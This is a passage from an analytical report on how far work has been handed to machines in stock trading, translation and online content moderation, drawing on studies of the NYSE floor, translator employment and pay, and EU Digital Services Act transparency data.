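The two studies measure different things, so both may be right. Without the floor, spreads during the day can widen even as the auction forecast gets more accurate. But Hu and Murphy's result means that human judgement can't explain all of the floor traders' contribution, because some of it depended on rules that shut others out. They also suggest that the brokers' special access may partly subsidise the market makers, who must keep offering narrow spreads during the day. The exchange had a financial stake in the answer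 too, since Hu and Murphy estimate that fees for the late orders brought it an extra $52–101 million in 2018.

The closure took away the trading floor and the brokers' special orders, but the market makers kept working from elsewhere. The floor was probably most valuable in unusual cases. On the day the brokers returned, two stocks opened late after regulatory halts, and floor brokers accounted for more than 27% of the volume in each auction despite a reduced headcount, according to NYSE (2020).

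If Brogaard and colleagues are right, human traders were still adding something in 2020 that algorithms couldn't replace, but the other 12 exchanges were already operating without them. A sector can apparently automate before machines match people at every part of the work. Investors paid for this through slightly wider spreads, which few would have noticed.

### What people still decide

Algorithms now place most individual stock orders without human intervention, roughly as Skinner used to predict. He expected people to have no part in running the markets, but they still have a role in nearly everything other than placing individual orders.

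Clients and fund managers still set the mandate, meaning what a fund is for and what it may buy. Trading firms decide which strategies to run and how much they are prepared to lose. ESMA describes a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective, and people define that objective. It also expects firms to approve and record every material change to an algorithm, and to be able to suspend an algorithm without asking its supplier.

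Faster trading changed how people could control it. The Brattle Group reports that a high-frequency trade took several seconds in the early 2000s and milliseconds or even microseconds by 2010. With several seconds, a trader might just have had time to cancel a bad order. With a millisecond, people can only set limits beforehand or switch off the whole program afterwards. They may not do so in time, as the "flash crash" of May 2010 showed when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes.

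Control over the program can weaken too. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments may add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The people responsible would then have approved changes without approving the resulting program.

### Fewer floor brokers and a handful of winners

The number of floor brokers at the NYSE fell from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred before the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. NYSE counted 274 in 2012, so most of the loss had happened by then. As with tellers, a count by job title can mislead. This one leaves out the people trading firms hired to write and supervise algorithms, so it doesn't show how much trading employment fell overall.

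The evidence on concentration is better. *High-Frequency Trading*, a primer with the same title as the congressional report, reports that about 400 firms, or 2% of US trading firms, are behind high-frequency trades in US shares. Research cited by the Congressional Research Service found that even among these firms, profits went consistently to a handful, while new entrants earned less and were more likely to leave. After accounting for market risk, firms that mostly accepted other traders' offers earned annual returns of about 91%, compared with 23% for firms that mostly posted their own.

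The boom was short for most of the others. Rosenblatt's estimates imply that HFT firms' combined daily profit on US shares fell from about $3.3 million in 2009 to $0.8 million in 2012, as both their volume and their profit per share halved. Several firms closed in 2012. One founder of a large HFT firm complained of doing everything better than before but making less money.

Some of the remaining human jobs on the NYSE floor are at automated trading firms. NYSE lists six market makers, including Citadel Securities and Virtu, and the Congressional Research Service counts Citadel and Virtu among the major high-frequency trading firms.

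Order execution is concentrated in a less visible way. The provider that Beason and Wahal studied served 961 clients with four standard algorithms, which other firms often offered under their own brands. Each client chose its own investments, but the designers of the four algorithms shaped how all 961 traded. A change to one algorithm could affect hundreds of institutions at once, some of which may not have known who wrote the algorithm.

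### Other markets and the choice of investments

In September 2009 TABB forecast that HFT would become as dominant in global markets as it already was in US shares, unless regulation changed sharply. The forecast covered options, futures, currencies and credit, which includes corporate bonds. It gave no date, but it was more specific than most predictions drawn from an early sector. TABB recognised that no regulator had prepared these markets as the SEC had prepared the stock market, but it expected cheaper computing, lower commissions and open access to trading venues to have the same effect.

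European shares should have been the easiest case for using US trading as a sentinel, since the product was the same. TABB estimated that HFT's share of US trading rose from 35% in 2007 to 61% in 2009. The Brattle Group put the European share at 30–40% in 2011, which suggests that Europe lagged the US by about four years. At that lag, HFT would have reached 61% in Europe in 2013, but ESMA found 43% at most. Easthope and Lee, however, put the US share at 42% in 2009, which fits a four-year lag almost perfectly. Whether US trading predicted European adoption therefore depends on which US estimate is right. In Asia the share was only 5–10% in 2011. Easthope and Lee had expected stricter regulation and slower exchange systems to hold back some strategies outside the US.

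Currency trading has also been partly automated. By April 2026, automation dominated spot trading, the immediate exchange of one currency for another, according to Bloomberg (2026). It was less common in non-deliverable forwards, contracts that let people bet on or insure against changes in currencies that are hard to trade abroad, because there were too few willing buyers and sellers. Customers also still relied on relationships with large banks when markets were volatile or a deal was complicated.

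Bonds present a similar difficulty. A company usually has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, and many of them don't trade on a given day. This leaves little data for an algorithm that depends on a steady stream of prices. TABB reported in 2009 that HFT was already present in the more liquid parts of the credit market, but that doesn't mean HFT dominated trading there. The primer ranks equities first among asset classes for algorithmic trading.

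Equities therefore seem to have been a fair guide to other standardised products with many buyers and sellers, but a poor guide to the rest of finance. This could have been known in advance, because TABB itself had noted that some HFT strategies relied on pricing arrangements at particular venues and might never work elsewhere.

Investors have delegated the choice of investments differently from the execution of trades. Statista's *Computerized Trading* describes models that weigh many conditions and create their own trading rules, but index funds are a much simpler kind of delegation. They buy whatever shares an index contains, without anyone at the fund judging each company. Hu and Murphy attribute the growing importance of the closing auction to the rise of these funds, which need to trade at the closing price. The auction's volume grew by about 150% between 2012 and 2020, to more than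 10% of all trading. This growth is only a rough sign of how far funds have delegated the choice of shares, because other investors use the auction too.

HFT's share of trading in 2009 would have been little help in predicting this, because choosing stocks and placing orders can be automated separately. An index fund can follow its rule while human brokers place the orders, and a manager who studies every company can leave all the trading to an algorithm.

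## Translation: machine output and the people who correct it

In translation, a machine now often chooses the words, and the translator who used to choose them checks the result, though sometimes no one does. This is nearly the reverse of stock trading, where people mostly kept the choice of what to buy and machines took over the buying.

### From translating to correcting

An agency that needed Czech subtitles for an American series used to send the video to a translator, who decided how each character should sound in Czech. With post-editing, the agency first runs the script through translation software, then pays the translator to correct the draft. It can also publish the draft unread.

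Pay drops sharply when agencies introduce post-editing. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a newsletter from June 2026, quotes the Czech subtitler Petr Čermoch on a large agency that cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made this change. To earn the same per hour, he would have to finish 3.3 minutes of video in the time he used to spend on one. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

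The agencies assume that correcting a machine draft is much quicker than translating. Translators reply that a proper check means reading the original and the draft side by side, and one called this two or three times harder than translating. These accounts come from people who have lost income, but part of the disagreement is about how thorough the check should be. A quick read for obvious mistakes probably is faster, and that is what the lower rate pays for, but translators say they still can't let any errors through.

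Translators who post-edit lose some control over the text as well as pay. A post-editor may change any line, so she keeps what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. But if she works 3.3 times as fast, she has 30% as much time for each line, and the machine's wording stays wherever she doesn't look closely. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander 2026), a Swedish news article, reports experts' warning that the more natural machine text sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter.

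This arrangement depends on more than the technology. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes it to labour relations, in which whoever hires the translator treats the machine's draft as mostly finished and reduces her role to "fixing" it. Staff translators at the European Commission can use machine output or ignore it, but freelancers on translation platforms have less say. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes platforms that collect ever more data from translators to improve the automation, and that also want to automate how jobs are assigned and evaluated.

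樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports from that year's Chinese industry survey that technology alone delivers nearly 30% of companies' translation tasks and that post-editing accounts for about another 40%. Even in the remaining 30% or so, few people work unaided, since 99.1% of professional translators use machines in some way. The Financial Times was told that more companies are now dropping the post-editor because they are satisfied with raw machine output.

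### Estimating the jobs that never appeared

The best-known study of the effect on employment is a 2025 paper by two Oxford economists, Llanos-Paredes and Frey. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. They used local search interest in Google Translate as a proxy for how much people in each place used machine translation.

Jobs for translators and interpreters grew more slowly in places that used machine translation more. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of a lecture on the research, puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less employment growth for each 1% rise in use. Frey, in his own account of the study, converts this into about 28,000 jobs nationally that would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023.

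Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used millions of job advertisements to study demand for language skills in other occupations. Demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese weakened in the places that used machine translation more, although the declines were smaller in IT and engineering. The effect reached well beyond the translation industry, but it came from the same tool doing the same task. For example, a clinic with a translation app might stop looking for a Spanish-speaking receptionist. The finding doesn't show whether AI would take over the receptionist's other work.

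A correlation between searches and jobs could have other explanations. Employers in a struggling city might cut their budgets, dismiss translators and turn to a free app, which would then appear to have caused the job losses. Llanos-Paredes and Frey address this with an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the use of Google Translate from place to place but affects translators' jobs in no other way. Using only the differences in use that the instrument predicts excludes those that come from budget cuts. This works only if the instrument has no other effect on jobs, which no statistical test can fully establish. As a further check, the study includes many placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where machine translation should have had no effect.

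### Do searches measure professional use?

Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation-software company wxrks, objects to using Google Translate searches as a proxy. In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, on the company's website, Gomes sets out Fairman's argument that ordinary people search for Google Translate to read a web page, while the companies that pay for most translation buy it through vendors and long-term contracts. Fairman adds that agencies rely on established networks of freelancers and don't advertise every job, so fewer advertisements needn't mean fewer jobs.

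The objection about advertisements does not apply to the result for translators, which rests on employment data. The objection about searches is more serious, because a law firm that signs a contract for translation software may never search for Google Translate.

The instrument partly addresses this objection. If searches are a noisy measure of professional use, the noise would normally make the estimated effect too small, and a valid instrument corrects for that. But it can't help if the searches reflect tourists reading menus rather than law firms buying software. It also can't show where the work went. Fairman suggests that some jobs moved abroad. Even within the United States, a company in Chicago may stop hiring a freelancer in Oregon, and a comparison of cities would then place the lost work in the wrong city.

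Freelance platforms provide a better test because they record paid transactions. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* uses Google's switch to neural networks in 2016–17 as a natural experiment and finds that it reduced the number of human translations sold on a large online market. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a before-and-after comparison of language pairs, in which sales of regular translations fell by 13–20% once Google Translate covered them. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators with similar freelancers in construction design and found that translators took on 9% fewer jobs after the release of ChatGPT. Platform buyers may behave differently from large companies, but these results don't depend on search data, and they all show an effect in the same direction as Llanos-Paredes and Frey's.

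### How employment grew anyway

US employment of translators and interpreters still grew, from 58,400 in 2010 to 69,400 in 2021, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*. Slator, a news site for the language industry, gives the official figure for 2023 as 78,300. The 28,000 missing jobs are the gap between actual employment and what it could have been without machine translation. Adding them to the 2023 count gives 106,300, so employment grew by about 2.3% a year from 2010 to 2023 when it could have grown by 4.7%.

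That is a high baseline. Slator reported an official forecast of 18% growth between 2016 and 2026, or 1.7% a year, though the forecasters may already have allowed for machine translation. The Financial Times describes a steep rise in the number of translators before 2010 that almost stopped as Google Translate became popular, which makes a high baseline more believable. Still, the evidence that machine translation slowed hiring is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 28,000, which also depends on scaling differences between cities up to the whole country.

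Employment has since stopped growing and started to fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* lists 73,900 jobs in 2025, 5.6% fewer than in 2023, and projects 75,400 by 2035. As late as 2023, employment was slightly ahead of the forecast made in 2016, but it would now have to rise by 6,400 in a year to meet that forecast.

Even the official count probably understates the change for translators because it includes interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, so new interpreting jobs can offset lost translation jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 51,560 interpreters and translators, 29% of them in schools and general hospitals, where most of the work is presumably interpreting. The bureau also expects demand for sign-language interpreters to grow as more deaf people make video calls through an interpreter.

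### Rising revenue and falling rates

Understanding AI reports that the median pay of US translators and interpreters fell 8% after inflation between 2010 and 2021. Their median pay is still above the median for all occupations, but the gap shrank from 25% in 2016 to 18% in 2025. The Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages are now below the economy-wide average, probably because high earners pull that average well above the median. Neither comparison includes the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs and have no employment contract to protect them from rate cuts.

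The industry's US revenue rose by 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, according to Frey. US consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so the industry shrank in real terms unless Frey's figures already allow for inflation. But the research firm CSA estimates that worldwide revenue from language services grew by 23% after inflation between 2012 and 2022.

Revenue can rise while rates fall if clients order enough extra text. CSA's analyst Arle Lommel told Understanding AI that a machine draft with human correction costs about 60% as much as a conventional translation. A client who spends the same budget can translate 67% more words. The agency's revenue stays level, but if the translator's rate falls in line with the price, she has to correct 67% more words to earn what she did before.

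Revenue is also a poor measure of how much of the work machines do. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander, who puts worldwide direct sales of machine translation at only $1.4 billion in 2025. That is less than 4% of the US industry's revenue in 2021. Machines do nearly all the world's translation by word count, but sales hardly reflect this because most of their output is free or comes with a general AI subscription. Official statistics can miss paid machine translation too. China's translation industry shrank in 2025, but 樊 notes that the count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation.

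### The European Commission's translators

The European Commission's translation department shows how a large institution can automate without mass dismissals. The earlier figures in this table come from Politico Europe's *Who killed the EU's translators?* (2023), and the 2025 figures come from the Commission's pages.

| | 2013 | 2022–23 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages translated | 2.0 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
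| Staff | 2,450 | 2,000 | 1,895 |
| Share outsourced | 26% | 36% | 36% |
| In-house pages per member of staff | 604 | 800 | 844 |

Excluding outsourced pages, the number of pages translated per staff member rose by 40%. Machine translation may explain this increase, along with heavier workloads and the department's other tools. Including outsourced pages would raise the figure to 62%.

The department shrank mainly by replacing fewer of the people who left. It recruited 112 translators in 2013 and 59 in 2022, so much of the harm fell on young translators who were never hired and so don't appear in counts of lost jobs. Those who stayed may have suffered too. A union president told Politico Europe that burnout had risen. Paperjam reports that in early 2025, over three quarters of translators at the separate centre that translates for EU agencies said their assignments were rarely or never sustainable.

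The output of the European Commission's machine translation service, eTranslation, has grown much faster than that of the Commission's human translators. According to the Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026), eTranslation processed 19 million pages in 2017, 197 million in 2023 and 890 million in 2025, when it processed 356 times as many pages as the translation department produced. But EU staff and outside users mostly want these raw translations for their own purposes, and nobody would have paid a person to translate more than a fraction of them. The department's in-house output rose slightly, from about 1.5 to 1.6 million pages.

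Law-making accounts for 57% of the department's work, according to the European Commission, and every language version of an EU law has the same legal force. Press releases don't have that status. Politico Europe's *EU gives more power to AI translation machines* (2023) reported that in June 2023 the Commission began publishing machine translations of some press releases with no human check. The aim was to reach journalists sooner and in more languages. Here machine translation replaced a human decision about the text, which it did not do for most of the 890 million pages.

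### Contracts, hospitals, novels and live speech

Legal translation still relies on people, partly because mistakes are expensive. Barbara Leon, a freelancer in Spain, told Understanding AI in 2023 that ChatGPT would translate the legal term "trust" as *confianza*, the Spanish word for confidence in someone. She counted 20 or 30 possible translations, depending on the law involved. Current models may well handle that example, but some courts and agencies also require an expert human translator to sign off, however good the software is.

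Medical work can still pay well for people with experience. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, follows four translators, including the founder of a small agency that now specialises in medicine. Her agency charged 3,500 yuan for a day of interpreting in 2017 and can now charge up to 8,000 for high-end work. Rates for ordinary written translation fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less. New translators used to gain experience on the cheap, simple jobs that were automated first. One agency is limited evidence, but it suggests that experienced specialists can prosper while few newcomers get the chance to build the same expertise.

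In publishing, resistance to machine translation is weakening. Harlequin France has confirmed that it was testing AI translation of its romance novels, according to a *New York Times* article that *Two Translation Stories* quotes. Romance series are a natural place to start, since a publisher needs many similar books quickly and an awkward sentence does little harm. After Harlequin's confirmation, a Beijing translation dean whom 樊 quotes still insisted in June 2026 that no reputable publisher would print a raw machine translation. The Guardian's *‘Being Human Helps’* (2026) describes European literary translators moving from original work to lower-paid post-editing.

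Live interpreting started to change later than written translation. Listeners need to hear each sentence at once, which leaves no time for post-editing. Customers can therefore go straight from a human interpreter to unchecked machine output, skipping the stage in which people correct machine drafts. Organisers of smaller Chinese events now use AI subtitles instead of interpreters, and 虎嗅网 reports that interpreting orders have fallen by at least 20%. Clients still hire people for confidential talks and difficult meetings.

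### What people concluded, and what happened to other writers

Translators had already worked alongside capable machines for years when ChatGPT appeared, so people looked to their experience to predict how AI would affect other jobs. Most of what they found was reassuring. In *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (April 2023), an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast said that AI wasn't replacing translators. Understanding AI concluded that workers elsewhere needn't fear losing their jobs overnight, because automation plays out over decades. As late as June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the predicted mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened.

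The employment figures were right, but the lesson about the pace of change was wrong for freelance writers. The 2025 review of AI and jobs describes a study in which both writing and translation work on freelance platforms declined after ChatGPT's release. Jobs disappeared faster than freelancers left, so competition grew. The Financial Times cites an Oxford index in which new online translation projects fell by almost 50% in the two years after the release. ChatGPT affected both groups at about the same time, so copywriters did not get the decade of slow adjustment that translators had had.

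Translation's lead time over other writing work is hard to state because it depends on the starting date. Translators felt the effects about six years before other writers, counting from Google's neural upgrade in 2016–17, or about twelve years before, counting from the 2010 app. A writer in 2023 who used either lag and translation's employment curve to forecast their own field would have expected years of slow employment growth. But translation had changed gradually because the early software was poor. By the time the technology could write advertising copy, it was good enough to affect many kinds of text at once.

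Translation was a better guide to the cause of automation in copywriting. Google first used the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, for translation in 2017, so the same technology was at work in both translation and copywriting. Translators could also have told copywriters that many customers would accept adequate text at a much lower price. Translation is a less certain guide to customer support, because a fluent reply can still fail to solve the customer's problem. The Financial Times finds a sharper contrast with software, where AI took over typing code and left experienced developers the design work they preferred, while translators lost the creative part of their work and were left with the checking.

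Translators' pay relative to other workers peaked around 2010, according to the Financial Times, while the official job count was still higher in 2023 than in 2021. For more than a decade, translators looked safe by headcount even as their work was losing its value, and people might have read the signal differently if they had watched pay instead.

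## Content moderation: how much enforcement runs without a person

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules about what its users may post. Unlike trading and translation, it has a public record of individual decisions. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms to file a statement of reasons each time they restrict a user's content, including whether the decision was automated.

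### The path of one post

Suppose a man in Lyon posts a video of a street fight on Facebook. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software can compare the video with material that Meta has already banned, and an AI model can estimate whether it breaks a rule, without anyone at Meta looking at it. Other users may also report the video.

If a video matches banned material, software typically removes it. If it doesn't match, an AI model can leave it up, demote it (show it to fewer people), remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Software also orders the reviewers' queue by how severe the violation seems, how likely it is and how fast the post is spreading. Software therefore picks the cases that reviewers decide, which is a form of what Moon and Boudreaux call AI agenda control.

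Penalties range from demoting a post to removing it and suspending the account, and Meta automates the mildest ones most. In the first half of 2025, software made 11% of Facebook's removals for violence and incitement in the EU, but all 5,635 of its demotions. For bullying, it made 15% of removals and all demotions. The man in Lyon would receive a statement of reasons and could appeal. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

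People still write the rules and approve the software. In March 2026, for example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced a new rule on when to remove posts about the QAnon conspiracy movement. X's *DSA Transparency Report* explains that reviewers check a sample of an algorithm's detections one by one before X launches it, and that engineers investigate if complaints or volumes later jump. The people who approve an algorithm don't see most of its decisions, much as trading firms set limits in advance because nobody can check each order.

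According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, examined 439 million decisions by eight social platforms and found that 99% applied uniformly across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. A few policy staff at one company can therefore change what people may post in about thirty countries.

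### What the Transparency Database records

The European Commission collects the statements in the DSA Transparency Database, which opened on 25 September 2023. Other online platforms had to start filing in February 2024. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) explains the two fields that record automation. "Automated detection" records whether software found the content, yes or no. "Automated decision" records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. If software flagged the Lyon video and a reviewer then removed it, the platform would enter "yes" for detection and "not automated" for the decision. The platforms fill in both fields themselves, and no outsider audits the answers.

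On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. Ten days earlier, it showed 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms, 42% of them fully automated. The increase in the automated percentage means little, because the two periods overlap by 170 days and rounding could account for nearly all of it.

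For earlier periods, published studies allow rougher estimates.

| Period | Statements | Fully automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 19–28 November 2023 | 131 million, very large platforms of all kinds | 72% of statements came from four platforms that automated most or all of their decisions |
| July–December 2025 | 630 million, eight social platforms | Between about 24% and 33% (calculated) |
| 180 days to 23 August 2026 | 3.71 billion, 365 platforms | 42% |
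| 180 days to 2 September 2026 | 3.80 billion, 367 platforms | 43% |

The four platforms in the first row are Google Shopping, TikTok, Google Maps and AliExpress. If they automated 60% of their decisions on average, their automated decisions alone would have brought the overall share to 43%. They probably automated more than 60%, so the headline share has probably fallen since 2023. The second row leaves out shops and app stores, so it isn't comparable with the others.

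All these figures cover only restrictions. When an AI model checks a post and leaves it up, the platform files nothing. Users put hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, according to Meta, and human reviewers can look at only a tiny fraction of them. If the figures also included decisions to leave a post up, the automated share would be close to 100% on any large platform.

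### How the mix of platforms moves the headline

The headline figure is a weighted average. If platform *i* files a share *w*ᵢ of all statements and automates a share *a*ᵢ of its own, the overall automated share is the sum of *w*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ across platforms. It can therefore change when platforms' shares of all statements change, even if each platform's automation rate stays the same.

If one large filer submits 60 of every 100 statements and automates 10% of them, while everyone else automates 90%, the overall automated share is (6 + 36) / 100, or 42%. If the large filer then halves its volume to 30 statements and nothing else changes, the share rises to (3 + 36) / 70, or 56%. A newspaper might report this as a surge in automation, even though no platform had automated any new kind of decision.

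Among social platforms, the mix has shifted the other way, toward platforms that automate less. TikTok, which automates the most, filed 54% of the eight platforms' statements in the four months that Papaevangelou and Votta studied, from September 2023 to January 2024, and 27% in the second half of 2025. If TikTok had fully automated 91% of its decisions in both periods, its contribution to the group's automated share would have dropped from 49 percentage points to 24.

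Google Shopping is the largest filer in the full database and supplied 52% of the statements in November 2023. Maynard, a data engineer, says in the blog post *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping files the large majority, nearly all for product listings that Google removed as out of scope for the marketplace. Maynard concludes that almost any total across platforms mostly measures Google Shopping. If the eight social platforms still file at the same rate, their 630 million statements would be about 17% of the latest six-month total. The headline total is therefore mainly about shopping, though many readers will take it to be about speech.

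If Google Shopping files two thirds of all statements, it can't be fully automating more than 64% of its decisions, because its automated decisions alone would then exceed the overall 43%. Kaushal and colleagues found that it automated most or all of its decisions in 2023. If that meant nearly all, Google has since changed either how it handles listings or how it fills in the form.

### What the platforms report about themselves

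Platforms also publish summary reports, which used to differ so much in format that they were hard to compare. The European Commission therefore imposed a common template from July 2025. The first reports using it appeared in February 2026 and the next round in August, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

TikTok's August report covers the first half of 2026, when the company removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today, a trade news site. In the previous half-year the automated share was 93.8%, and TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions had proved correct, the site reported. TikTok made 112 million removals in that half-year, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. About 105 million of those would have been automated, so an error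 rate of 2.4% implies about 2.5 million mistakes. The total a year earlier was 21.2 million, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, but that was before TikTok began counting comments.

Meta's report for the first half of 2025 predates the template but breaks removals down by type. Software made 81% of Facebook's removals of unpaid posts in the EU (19.3 million of 23.8 million).

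| Rule broken on Facebook | Removals | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Facebook's automated share also depends on the mix of violations it removes. Spam makes up nearly half of the removals, and without it the automated share drops to 66%. A wave of spam would raise that share even if reviewers still decided every case they decide now. Machines do best when a violation is visible in the image or repeats in bulk. Whether a remark counts as bullying depends on who said it to whom, and people still make most of those decisions.

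The harmonised reports for the second half of 2025 add measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of a system's detections that are violations, and recall is the share of all violations that it detects. Facebook reported a precision of 96% but a recall of 52%, so its systems missed nearly half of the violations. It still reported an accuracy of 100%, which is easy to achieve when almost every post is harmless. X reported at least 99% for both precision and recall. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. A recall of 0.15% would make its filters almost useless, so YouTube probably calculated that figure differently.

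Meta's global error figure has a similar problem. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. With 200 billion items, that would still allow almost 200 million mistakes. Dividing the errors by the number of items Meta removed would be more useful than dividing them by everything people posted.

### Where the database and the reports disagree

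The European Commission aligned the categories in the reports and the database so that people could check one against the other, according to its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that the eight largest social platforms filed in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' reports for the same months. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own terms, for which the database and the reports should match.

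| Platform | Company report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.3 million | 49.0 million |
| YouTube (users' content) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
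| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising arm filed roughly as many actions in the database as they reported. For users' content, YouTube reported well over a hundred times as many actions as it filed. About a third of TikTok's actions are missing from the database, and TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the period. TikTok's share of the statements therefore fell partly because filings are missing.

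The records also differ on how much moderation was automated. Trujillo and colleagues compared the automated share in each pair of records using Cohen's *h*, which runs from 0 for equal shares to about 3.14 for the largest possible gap. They counted partially automated decisions in the database as automated, which should have narrowed the differences. The value for YouTube's advertisements was still 1.5, even though the two counts of actions almost agree. Automated shares of 100% in one record and 54% in the other would give the same value. Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube all claimed far more automation in their reports than in their statements.

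Pinterest marked 99% of its statements as manual detection followed by a partially automated decision, but its report describes very high levels of full automation. The two may differ because a person judges an image once and software then removes every copy. Both descriptions would then be defensible, and the Commission has not defined "partially" precisely enough to settle which one applies.

X's statements are harder to explain. It filed only about 220,000, nearly all about synthetic media. It reported that practically all of these decisions involved no automation and were made on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. X describes algorithms that act without review when their past accuracy is high enough, and its *TERREG Report 2025* says it also moderates with large language models. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare X's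 statements and its summary report, since the summary report was among the best of the eight.

Meta's entries affect the headline figure most because there are so many of them. Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million statements in that half-year and marked none as fully automated. Meta's interpretation of that field could account for about five percentage points. If Meta had marked 81% of its statements as fully automated, in line with Facebook's earlier removals, and still files at the same pace, the Commission's front page would show about 48% instead of 43%.

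For these reasons, the headline figure is nearly useless for measuring delegation over time. A single platform's share for one type of violation, such as Facebook's 15% for bullying, is much more informative, as long as the platform keeps its definitions the same.

### The human moderators

In 2023 TikTok had both the heaviest automation and the most human moderators. It reported 5,827 moderators for the EU, or one for every 21,000 users, while YouTube had one for every 211,000. TikTok's total rose to 6,354 in the first half of 2024, according to Euronews (2024), although the company cut its English, French and German teams and added moderators not assigned to a specific language. It had six moderators for Estonian and none for Irish or Maltese.

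The number fell after that. TikTok reported 3,738 EU moderators for the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than two years earlier, although it had added 64 since the previous report. It now has one for every 51,000 users. If people made the 5.9% of removals that software didn't, each moderator removed about 13 items per working day. Most of their time must therefore go to posts they leave up, appeals and other work that the removal figures don't cover.

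X reported 2,496 moderators in 2023 and 1,275 in a later report, of whom 1,117 worked mainly in English. Other companies' numbers can't be compared over time. Meta had 1,362 moderators in 2023 and about 7,700 in March 2026, but the later figure includes people who also review content from outside the EU. YouTube had 1,974 in 2023 and more than 6,000 in late 2025, but it didn't assign most of the later group to any language or explain their role.

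Many moderators don't work for the platform whose rules they enforce. X's teams include staff from outside vendors, and Papaevangelou and Votta note that platforms often outsource both reviewing and the labelling of training data to poorer countries. When a platform ends a vendor's contract, the lost jobs may not be counted among its own layoffs. X trains its models partly on cases its moderators have decided, so moderators help automate their own work, as translators do on some platforms.

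Meta's recent history shows that a policy change can affect enforcement more than technology does. In January 2025 the company announced that it would allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) later described a "more targeted" use of automated systems. Over that year Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74%, according to a study by the group Digitalt Ansvar cited in the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. Meta could still detect the kinds of posts it used to moderate, but managers had decided to leave more of them alone, and both software and reviewers had fewer rules to enforce.

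In March 2026 Meta moved towards replacing reviewers by starting to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement. By its next EU report, the number of moderators had fallen from about 7,700 to about 5,900, according to Social Media Today, which says the drop may be linked to Meta's earlier plan to replace human moderators with AI. Faults in such systems spread quickly. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, an increase that would have required mistakes by many human reviewers.

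### Benefits, hiring and credit

Moderation can't have been an early warning for credit, because lenders were scoring applicants by formula for decades before social media existed. It is unclear at best whether moderation was automated before benefits decisions. By the time the DSA database opened in 2023, Australia had already introduced and abandoned Robodebt, a scheme that used automated income averaging to claim money back from people on welfare. Of credit, benefits and hiring, only hiring could plausibly have been automated after moderation, and the DSA figures start too late to show how long after.

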